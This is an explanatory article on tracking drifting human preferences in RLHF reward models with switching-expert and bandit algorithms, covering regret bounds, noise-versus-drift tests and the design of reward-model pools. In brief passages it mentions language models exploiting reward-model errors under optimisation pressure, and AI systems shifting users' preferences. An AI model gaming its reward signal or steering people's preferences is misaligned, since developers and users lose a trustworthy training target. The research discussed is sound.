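# Tracking drifting human preferences with switching-expert online learning algorithms

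## Reward models, expert advice and why a fixed target fails

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's responses. Developers use the scores to train the system or to choose among its answers. People's preferences change, and the AI system may itself help change them, but developers usually fit the reward model to one collection of judgements, as though preferences were fixed.

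Online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving one item at a time, includes a family of algorithms for tracking the best predictor as it changes. The main ones date from the 1990s, and their guarantees hold for any sequence of data. To apply them to drifting preferences, a developer keeps several candidate reward models, checks each against incoming human choices, and shifts weight towards whichever currently predicts best. The guarantees only bound prediction error, but a reward model also has to guide the training of another system, and it is not obvious how much such a bound helps with that.

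### From comparisons to a reward model

The raw material is the comparison: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. (Zuma held the office until February 2018, so a rater in 2017 would have had good reason to choose the other way.)

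The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. A score of 7 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 3 from another.

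To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters to maximise the average of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. This is the same as minimising log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, measured in nats. If only the last layer is trained, this is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, each 4,096 numbers long for LLaMA 7B.

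In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) this is the middle step of three. Developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations of good answers, then fit the reward model, then train the language model to produce answers that score well, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization. What they maximise in the last step is

expected reward − τ × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

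where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model under enough pressure will exploit its errors. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share its title with the survey, describes the reward signal as at best a proxy objective and over-optimisation as a standing hazard. Lambert also puts RLHF in its present place, as one part of post-training beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, which leaves it just as dependent on when people made them.

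That dependence is easy to overlook because the fitting procedure ignores dates. Its objective is a sum over comparisons, which is the same in any order. Suppose raters choose the more detailed of two answers 80% of the time in the first half of data collection and 20% of the time in the second. The best single fit is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a reward gap of zero. This fit describes the raters in neither half, and it doesn't train the language model to favour either kind of answer.

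### How preferences drift

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) observes that most RLHF pipelines train a single reward model on pooled data, although human preferences are "neither homogeneous nor static". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly criticizes work on moral preferences, much of which relies on what people chose at one time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces discussion of the problem to a 2023 list of open problems in RLHF and mentions one formal treatment, the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the AI's actions can change what a person wants.

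Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes real drift, where the probability of an outcome given the inputs changes, from virtual drift, where only the mix of inputs changes. For a reward model, real drift means that people now choose differently between the same two responses. Virtual drift means that they have started asking about other things. Their preferences are the same, but this can still affect which candidate reward model predicts best, if one is good on programming questions and another on medical ones.

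Drift also differs in its course over time. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated three patterns on streams of 10,000 examples:

- Abrupt drift: the old rule gives way to the new one at a single point, halfway through the stream.
- Gradual drift: the old rule blends into the new one over 1,000 examples. Dasari's illustration is user preferences that shift over weeks.
- Recurring drift: after the halfway point, two rules alternate every 1,000 examples, as weekday and weekend habits might.

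Usage of "gradual" varies somewhat. Khan and Sadaoui use it only for a period in which old and new judgements occur side by side, and call a change that passes through intermediate states "incremental". Dasari's simulation is closer to incremental change. With human raters, gradual change would mean that people convert one at a time, and incremental change that everyone moves by degrees. In anonymous pooled comparisons, both look like a choice probability sliding from one value to another, so "gradual" can describe either.

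An algorithm that switches between whole reward models suits abrupt drift best. It can follow gradual drift only in steps, and the pool of candidates limits how small those steps can be. Recurring drift is a reason to keep old candidates.

### Prediction with expert advice

In the running example, a developer has 10 candidate reward models and a stream of 10,000 comparisons. Preferences change four times during the stream, and the best candidate changes each time. If the changes are evenly spaced, they divide the stream into five stretches of 2,000 comparisons.

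In the language of online learning, each candidate is an expert, meaning simply any predictor in the pool, and the algorithm that combines them is the learner. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, set out the protocol for log loss. With comparisons as the data, and exponential weights as the learner, a round goes like this:

1. Each expert gives a probability that the person will prefer response A to response B.
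2. The learner averages these probabilities, using its current weights. At the start all weights are equal.
3. The person chooses. The learner and every expert incur log loss.
4. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−loss) and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

If two experts give A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a learner that weights them equally predicts 0.5. If the person then chooses A, the experts' losses are 0.22 and 1.61 nats, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner's next prediction for the same kind of pair is 0.68. A second choice of A raises the first expert's weight to 0.94.

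The step with exp(−loss) is Bayes' rule under log loss, because exp(−loss) is then the probability that the expert gave to what happened. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, lists several names for the method, including the Weighted Average Algorithm and the exponentially weighted mixture forecaster. Under log loss, it is also the same as Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm.

The learner averages the reward models' probabilities rather than their scores, so it doesn't matter that scores from different models have no common scale. An average of Bradley–Terry models gives a valid probability for every pair of responses, but it is generally not a Bradley–Terry model itself, so there may be no single set of rewards whose differences reproduce all of those probabilities. A developer who needs one score per response for reinforcement learning has to get it some other way, and the guarantee below does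 not cover that step.

The guarantee concerns static regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the single best expert in hindsight. Write L for the learner's total loss, Lᵢ for that of expert i, B for that of the best expert, and N for the number of experts. In each round the learner's probability for what happened equals the sum of exp(−Lᵢ) after the round divided by the same sum before it. Multiply over all rounds and everything cancels except the last sum and the first, which was N. So

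exp(−L) = (1/N) × Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ) ≥ (1/N) × exp(−B)

and therefore L − B ≤ ln N.

For ten reward models, the bound is 2.3 nats in total, however many comparisons the stream contains. Doubling the pool adds 0.69 nats. The proof assumes nothing about how people make their choices or how the experts arrive at their predictions, so the bound holds even if an opponent picks both to make the learner do badly. No algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, point out that in the general form of the game an opponent can force a regret of ln N on any algorithm in the first round.

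Koolen and de Rooij stress that the same equation also limits how well the learner can do. An average of the terms exp(−Lᵢ) cannot exceed the largest of them, so the learner never does better than the best single expert, which may be poor when preferences change four times.

Researchers therefore use other measures. Tracking regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best sequence of experts with a given number of switches (four in the running example). Adaptive regret is the learner's loss on a chosen interval, say comparisons 2,001 to 4,000, minus that of the best expert on the same interval. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* for settings that react to the learner. It is the learner's loss minus the loss from a fixed course of action, taking into account how people would have reacted to that course.

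### Why plain exponential weighting fails

The two experts from earlier assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the same outcome. If people choose in line with the first expert for 2,000 comparisons, the outcome occurs 80% of the time. The log-odds in favour of the first expert rise by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, each time the outcome occurs and fall by the same amount each time it doesn't. The average gain is (0.8 − 0.2) × 1.39 = 0.83 nats per comparison, so the log-odds reach about 1,660 nats after 2,000 comparisons.

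Now preferences reverse, and the outcome occurs 20% of the time. The log-odds fall by 0.83 nats per comparison, and the learner needs about 2,000 further comparisons to get back to even. Until the last few of them it goes on predicting 0.8. These are the expected losses in nats:

| Predictor | First 2,000 | Next 2,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert (always 0.8) | 1,001 | 2,664 | 3,665 |
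| Second expert (always 0.2) | 2,664 | 1,001 | 3,665 |
| Exponential weights | 1,001 | 2,664 | 3,665 |
| Constant prediction of 0.5 | 1,386 | 1,386 | 2,773 |
| Switch at the reversal | 1,001 | 1,001 | 2,002 |

The learner's static regret is within the bound of ln 2, but its tracking regret is more than 1,600 nats. Over the 4,000 comparisons, it would have done better to ignore both experts and toss a coin. In the running example, if preferences alternate between two of the ten candidates, exponential weights favors the wrong one throughout the second and fourth stretches, which together make up 4,000 of the 10,000 comparisons.

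The delay is the same with experts at 0.6 and 0.4 as with experts at 0.8 and 0.2, provided people's choices match. The log-odds build up ten times more slowly, but they also come down ten times more slowly, so the delay is again 2,000 comparisons. In general, if the old favourite gains g nats per comparison over n comparisons, and the new one then gains h per comparison, the delay is about n × g/h. It therefore grows in proportion to how long people were consistent before their preferences changed.

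Adding a cautious expert to the pool can make matters worse. If a third expert always predicts 0.5, the learner moves to it within about 600 comparisons of the reversal, which limits the damage. But the 0.5 expert has a long lead over the expert that is now right and loses it slowly, so the learner would need about 6,600 comparisons under the new preference to switch to the right expert. In the running example, the preference changes again long before that.

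At 1,660 nats the second expert's weight is also around 10 to the power −722, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold. A program that stores the weights directly will round this one to zero after about 900 comparisons, and no later evidence can raise a weight of zero. Storing logarithms prevents the rounding but not the delay. To reduce the delay, the learner must keep the log-odds from growing without limit. Fixed share, the best-known solution, does this by moving a small fraction of each expert's weight to the others after each comparison.

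## Telling a change of preference from noise

An algorithm that allows for switches usually predicts slightly worse than plain exponential weighting when preferences don't change, so a developer needs evidence that they are changing before using one. A rater picking response A in March and response B in June is not enough evidence, because people often answer the same question differently without wanting anything different.

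### Five reasons why answers change

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed view | A rater has come to prefer short answers | Ask the same rater about the same pair months later |
| Random inconsistency | Two responses are nearly tied, and the rater picks either | Repeat the pair within one session |
| Rater's state | A tired rater picks whichever answer is quicker to read | Compare choices early and late in a shift |
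| Changed pool of raters | A new contractor supplies different people | Follow the same raters over time |
| Changed question | "Which is better?" becomes "Which is more helpful?" | Assign both wordings at random for a while |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose rewards are fixed will still sometimes give different answers to the same comparison. If they choose A over B with probability p, their answers to two showings of the pair will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.8 and 9.5% when p is 0.95.

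Reversals should then be common on close calls and rare on easy ones, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern. In the larger of its two experiments, 82 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants stuck to their usual choice about 99% of the time on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three that divided people. Accidental choices explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of trials. Judgements of AI responses show a similar pattern. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

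Some answers reflect no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to opinions the rater had constructed on the spot, while only one appeared to reflect a genuine but unsettled preference. This classification relies on the researchers' judgement and covers only inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common such answers are overall.

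The average preference can shift when the mix of raters changes, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose that 70% of comparisons come from a group that chooses the concise answer 80% of the time, and the rest from a group that chooses it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 65%. If the first group's share falls to 40%, the pooled rate falls to 50%. The groups may differ in something other than age or country, such as how consistently they rate. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Hiring more consistent raters could therefore look like the public becoming more cautious.

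### The kidney-allocation study

*Moral Change or Noise?* used the same kidney-allocation setting with many more people. Each hypothetical patient had eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise them.

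For each repeated scenario, the researchers counted how often a participant departed from their own usual choice. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, and it was lowest where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The flip rate, which is the share of repeated pairs that get two different answers, would be higher. Someone who departs from their usual choice 15% of the time will disagree with themselves on about a quarter of repeated pairs (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). The count also mixes repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so it doesn't separate noise from change, although the study's design would allow this.

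A second analysis comes closer to measuring drift. The researchers fitted a simple logistic model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of different sessions' models on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. The longer the time between two sessions, the less their models agreed. The rank correlation was only −0.12, but constant noise would not produce this decline, because it would lower agreement equally at short and long gaps. Other explanations are possible. For example, the correlation pools all participants, so the people who took longer to return may have been less consistent.

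Participants also differed in how they changed. The researchers divided them at the median on both measures:

- 147 were stable on both. They tended to simplify over time, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- 49 gave steady answers, but their fitted models changed. They simplified too.
- 55 gave inconsistent answers, but their fitted models stayed much the same, as one would expect from noise around a fixed preference.
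- 153 were unstable on both. They used many features and kept changing the weight they gave to each.

Participants unstable on both measures were harder to predict than the stable group. Their error rate was 16 percentage points higher when the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry neural network on each person's answers, and 5 points higher with a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's. These gaps alone aren't evidence of drift, since random answers are hard to predict whenever people give them. Better evidence comes from training on one session and testing on later ones. For the participants unstable on both measures, error rose with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four cases.

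Participants who completed five sessions took 201 hours on average, a little over eight days, and the first three sessions took under four days. Over such a short period, a preference that wobbles around a fixed point looks much like one that is wandering away for good. Over a year, only the second could move far from where it started, so multiplying up the weekly rate of change doesn't give a reliable yearly rate. Two weeks of data also can't show how people respond to a new law, a change in social norms or long experience with an AI system. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods, and note that they asked laypeople about hypothetical patients.

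Repeat ratings over longer gaps are harder to find. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them more than once, with months between attempts. The reader divided each myth in much the same places each time, but the labels changed in all three. The changes followed a pattern, with similar sequences of labels starting one step apart. One reader's results on such an unusual task are weak evidence about raters in general, but they are a reason not to treat every unexplained change as random.

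### How training, wording and strain move answers

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed people's answers while holding the reward function fixed. They taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short drives. Drives can be compared by the points earned along the way (partial return) or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible (regret). A drive that collects coins while heading the wrong way can have a higher partial return than the other drive but also a higher regret, which makes it worse by that measure.

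Training people to use either of these rules moved their answers significantly towards it, with ten people in each group. When participants then played an unfamiliar game, the training in partial return still had an effect but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret takes more effort to work out.

Changing only the question had weaker effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the decision-making question again had no significant effect. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", had no significant effect in the intended direction but moved answers significantly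 towards regret. The experiments, all with driving games, give decent evidence that instructions matter but thin evidence about the wording of questions. New rater guidelines are still likely to produce what looks like abrupt drift on the day they take effect.

There is less evidence on the rater's state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain leads raters to favour emotionally validating responses. In their model, if a fraction f of answers comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing a given response by δ, the probability across all answers rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap grows from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more answers under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. If the amount of strain varied from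 month to month, the reward model would appear to drift with it.

The paper contains a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data. Its proposed pilot would examine the outputs of three versions of an open language model to check that the measures work. The pilot could not show that strain caused any difference between the versions. Testing this directly would require company records of what each rater had seen and when. A developer with timestamps and rater identities can at least check whether choices shift during a session.

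*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a little data on delayed judgements. Its browser extension, BITE, collects a rating just after a conversation with a chatbot, and another when a related email suggests the person may have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of a general decline, because trust was one of five qualities tested and the ratings came from only eight people.

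The interviews are more informative. One participant had relayed a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Their opinion of the answer changed, but they presumably wanted accurate answers all along. A reward model that could check facts would have scored the response low from the start, so the remedy here is to improve the reward model rather than switch to another.

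### A test against the noise floor

The noise floor is the expected flip rate when no preference has changed. Psychologists who study choices between gambles have a method for estimating it. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, assume that a person's true preference does not change during a short session, so any reversal within it is an error. A reversal between sessions may be an error or a change in the true preference.

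Suppose that a person answers against their true preference with probability e, and that a fraction c of true preferences reverse between sessions. The flip rate within a session is then

w = 2e(1 − e)

Between sessions, an unchanged preference produces a flip with probability w, and a reversed one with probability 1 − w. The flip rate between sessions is therefore

b = (1 − c)w + c(1 − w) = w + c(1 − 2w)

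and so c = (b − w) / (1 − 2w). If raters reverse 15% of their answers within sessions and 25% between them, then c is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Of every seven preferences, roughly one has reversed. The formula is safest on groups of similar items, because error rates differ so much between easy and close calls. The assumptions needn't hold exactly: Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the assumptions, and found the method robust to certain violations.

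Repeats within a session have a blind spot, however. Someone who is tired on Tuesday gives both of Tuesday's answers while tired, so a difference from Friday's may reflect only a bad day. A developer therefore needs repeats at three distances:

1. Pick a fixed set of response pairs, some clear and some close, before seeing any answers to them. Keep the question and the instructions the same throughout.
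2. Show each pair twice in a session, well apart, with the two responses swapped. The flip rate is the noise within a session.
3. Show the same pairs to the same raters a few days later. A higher flip rate points to short-lived states or quick changes of mind.
4. Show them again after some months. Any further rise is evidence of lasting change.
5. Count the flips in each direction. With constant noise, as many should go from A to B as from B to A. If 125 flips divide 80 to 45, the p-value is about 0.002.
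6. At the later date, give the same pairs to new raters from the same pool, to see whether repetition itself has changed the answers.

Step 5 matters most for a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, because it responds only to the net change in preferences. If equal numbers of people change their minds in each direction, the pooled probability stays the same and the reward model has no change to track, even though a model of any one of those people's preferences would have one.

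Step 6 is there because making a choice can affect later answers. Psychologists have long asked whether choosing between two objects makes people like the chosen one more. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) points out that choosing may just make people think harder about a ranking they already have, in which case several standard experiments would show a change of preference where there was none. Practice can also reduce errors. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), a study of repeated choices under risk, most subjects made at most one mistaken choice by their fifth time through the same options. The paper warns that too many repeats will tire people. Since practice and fatigue both change the error rate, the developer should re-estimate the noise floor in each period.

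The number of repeats depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. To tell a flip rate of 15% from one of 25%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.10² ≈ 247

or about 250 repeated items per period. In the running example, that is an eighth of each stretch of 2,000 comparisons. Smaller changes cost much more. Telling 15% from 20% takes about 900 items per period. If only 5% of preferences have reversed, the flip rate rises from 15% to 18.5%, and detecting that takes about 1,800.

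These figures treat every answer as independent, but answers from the same rater tend to resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for clustered answers, the Kish design effect, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m would be the number of repeated items per rater and ρ the correlation between one rater's answers. If ρ is 0.1, a required sample of 250 rises to 475 with ten items per rater and to almost 1,500 with 50. It is therefore better to spread the repeated items across many raters.

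The test can't detect every kind of false change. If a rater used to read "helpful" as "thorough" and now reads it as "brief", their answers will be consistent before and after the switch, and the test will wrongly count this as a change of preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss differences of interpretation, which call for other methods such as interviews.

### Which changes should a system follow?

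Even a well-measured change may not be one that a reward model should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, which come from reflection or experience, and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. This distinction is hard to apply to the study's own results. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them or may have been saving effort, and their choices look the same either way. The paper concludes that choice data alone can't show which changes are legitimate and recommends asking people for their reasons.

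Ghafouri and colleagues would act earlier, before training, by excluding or downweighting answers that reflect no preference. They would keep some inconsistent answers, because someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. Filtering also affects whose judgement counts. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

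Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want developers to train raters and design questions so that people's answers fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. They argue that this changes how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In their experiments, the researchers knew the reward function because they had taught it to participants. Developers working with real preferences have no such reference point, so they couldn't easily tell whether they had helped people express their preferences or persuaded them to change them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues want delayed ratings to supplement immediate ones. They don't say which of the two is correct, and they acknowledge that hindsight may distort the later judgement.

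A switching algorithm can't determine which comparisons should update its weights, because log loss treats all answers alike. If raters are tired every evening, a candidate reward model that predicts tired raters well will gain weight every evening. A model that predicts changes caused by the AI system itself will gain weight in the same way. The developer therefore has to choose which comparisons to use, and should base that choice on information other than the answers, such as time on task or the version of the instructions. Filtering out answers because they disagree with the model that currently has the most weight would also remove the first signs of a real change.

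## Choosing candidate reward models and scoring them

After deciding which comparisons to trust, the developer needs candidate reward models to test on them. Any predictor can serve as an expert, but a switching algorithm can track a change in preferences only if some expert in the pool already represents the new preferences.

### What to put in the pool

| Expert | Useful when | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
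| A reward model for each type of user | The mix of people changes | Labelled data for each type, and a full model to run for each |
| A head (output layer) for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety | People weigh familiar qualities differently | Separate labels for each quality, but little computation |
| Snapshots trained on different periods | Old preferences return | Storage, and a full model to run for each unless they share most of their network |
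| Models that go on learning | Nobody foresaw the new preference | Training throughout, as well as running |

When each expert models one user type, exponential weights settles on the single expert with the lowest loss, even if a blend would predict better. In the earlier 70:30 mix of two groups, which chose the concise answer 80% and 30% of the time, it settles on the larger group's expert, which has a loss of 0.708 nats per comparison. That is worse than a coin toss, at 0.693, and the correct blend, at 0.647. Including several fixed blends as additional experts remedies this. The blends require no extra runs of the reward models and add little to the regret bound.

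Blends of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness matter too. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, fine-tuned one reward model on comparisons about helpfulness and another on comparisons about harmlessness. Each matched people's choices about 73% of the time on its own kind of comparison and about 32% of the time on the other kind, which is worse than guessing. A pool with only these two models would be a poor fit for raters who want some of both qualities.

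The computation a pool needs depends mostly on how much of the network its experts share. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a computationally heavy method in which each expert is a separate copy of a pretrained language model, given a new final layer and fine-tuned in full on a different random half of the data. Ten such models with 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, need 140 gigabytes, and scoring one comparison takes 20 forward passes. Lee and colleagues instead attached 100 heads to one shared model with 2 billion parameters, which added 0.03% to the parameters and less than 1% to time and memory. Most of the benefit came from the first 25 heads.

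Heads that share a network may all learn the same thing. To keep the heads different, Lee and colleagues add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each one. This worked in their experiments but isn't guaranteed to work.

Sharing also keeps snapshots small. If the developer retrains only the last layer, a snapshot of a model with 4,096 features is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. Ten years of weekly snapshots would take up less than 10 megabytes.

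Of the models in the table, only those that keep training can learn a preference absent from the original data. They also forget old preferences as they learn new ones, so it makes sense to keep frozen copies too. The developer must score a model that is still training on each comparison before training on it, or the model will get credit for memorising the answer. For the same reason, the developer should score frozen copies only on comparisons outside their training data.

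### When one comparison scores every model

A human choice between two responses tests every reward model in the pool, since each has already made a prediction. Researchers call this a full-information problem because the learner observes how every reward model performed, including those with almost no weight. A stored comparison can also score a reward model created after the person answered.

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) first ran four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and recorded whether each model judged each pair correctly. Later, while training a language model, they had no human labels. One reward model judged each new pair, and the only feedback was how training went with that judgement. This second stage is a bandit problem, in which the learner finds out only about the option it chose.

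The problem also becomes a bandit problem if the developer can't afford to run the whole pool. That should be rare with human comparisons, since running ten reward models on a pair usually costs far less than paying someone to judge it. Even when the whole pool runs, some experts may apply only to certain prompts, and comparisons give no information about pairs that nobody judged. The missing information about unjudged pairs matters when the learner chooses the pairs, as in dueling bandits.

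### LASeR: selecting reward models during training

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice of reward model as a bandit problem throughout. Their system trains a language model, in most experiments Llama-3-8B, with the help of four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. For each batch of 16 prompts:

1. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB estimates from the content of the prompts how well each reward model would do. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it keeps trying models it knows little about, and picks the highest total.
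2. The chosen reward model ranks the language model's responses, producing pairs of better and worse ones.
3. The language model trains on these pairs.
4. The bandit receives a payoff, which is higher the lower the training loss.

These are the average accuracies on three reasoning benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of all four scores | 73.65% |
| Weighted average, with weights updated after each batch | 74.05% |
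| Best single reward model, known only in hindsight | 75.13% |
| Only the pairs on which the reward models agree most | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

On open-ended requests, LASeR's responses beat those of the plain average in 72.69% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Training also took about half as long, since only one reward model had to run at a time.

The weighted average in the table uses multiplicative weights, a method closely related to exponential weights. Its poor results are little evidence about how well such methods track drift, because the benchmarks have fixed answers and no preferences changed during the tests.

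Wu and Lu got less encouraging results from LASeR. With four other reward models, it did worse than the best single one on all five of their benchmarks. They report that LinUCB often kept choosing the same reward model after a few batches. Their own system, BayesianRouter, chooses separately for each pair and starts from what it learned on the human-labelled data. It beat the best single model on all five benchmarks. Wu and Lu were promoting a rival method, but one of their tests helps to explain the difference. It showed that the human-labelled data contributed more to BayesianRouter's accuracy than feedback from training did. On 2,939 pairs with known human answers, the reward models it chose were right 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% when it used only the human-labelled data and 85.7% when it used only the feedback.

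LASeR adapts its choice of reward model to the task rather than to changes over time. It used the Qwen reward model about half the time on mathematical requests, but favoured two others on creative writing. The payoffs stabilised after six to eight rounds of training. Nguyen and colleagues then froze a selector trained on chat requests and reused it for the reasoning tasks. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 76.24%, so a fixed rule for matching reward models to tasks was evidently enough.

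LASeR would probably miss a change in people's preferences, because it receives no human answers as it runs. Its payoff favours judgements that the language model learns easily, so an outdated reward model could score well if it agrees with what the language model already tends to write. Relatedly, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit may wrongly favour a reward model built from the same model that writes the responses.

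### Why log loss suits the theory

With human labels, the developer can score each reward model by log loss on its Bradley–Terry probabilities. The advantage of log loss is a property called mixability. A loss is η-mixable if, for any predictions by the experts and any weights wᵢ, there is a single prediction whose loss, whatever happens, is at most

−(1/η) × ln Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ)

*Logistic Regression* (2018) gives the resulting bound on static regret, which is (ln N)/η for any number of rounds. Adamskiy and colleagues show that bounds on adaptive regret carry over in the same way, so the guarantees for fixed share apply too. For log loss, η is 1, and the required prediction is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

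Averaging the reward gaps instead requires a stronger property, exp-concavity. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this loss is mixable with η = 1 for reward gaps of any size, but exp-concave only with η = exp(−D) when the gaps lie between −D and D. For ten experts, the bound rises from 2.3 nats to 342 when D is 5, and to more than 50,000 when D is 10. Giving both answers equal probability in 10,000 comparisons would lose only 6,931 nats, so a bound of 50,000 is useless for that many comparisons.

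In practice, log loss can penalise an expert too heavily for one confident mistake. Lee and colleagues weighted their heads using up to ten labelled comparisons at a time. On one set of prompts that a model should decline to answer, accuracy after ten comparisons was 71.3% when they weighted heads by number of errors and 62.3% when they used log loss. They attribute the gap to log loss having no upper limit, so a single mislabelled comparison can remove nearly all of a good head's weight.

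A single confident mistake can give an expert a very large log loss. A developer can limit this by replacing each probability p with 0.98p + 0.01, so that no expert loses more than 4.6 nats on any comparison. This is better than counting errors instead, because that loss is not mixable and its standard bound grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. For ten experts and 10,000 comparisons, the bound allows about 107 extra errors. To allow for reward models that are too confident or too cautious, the developer can also enter each model several times, with its scores multiplied by different constants.

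### Mixing probabilities or averaging rewards

Suppose one reward model, with a weight of 0.3, scores response A 4 points above response B. A second, with a weight of 0.7, scores A 1 point below B. The weighted average gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 in favour of A.

| | Probability of choosing A | Loss if A is chosen | Loss if B is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Second model | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
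| Mixed probabilities | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Averaged rewards | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The two methods favour different responses. Averaging rewards gives more influence to a model with large scores, whether or not those scores are justified. Doubling the first model's scores would raise the mixed probability only from 0.48 to 0.49, but it would raise the probability from averaged rewards from 0.62 to 0.85.

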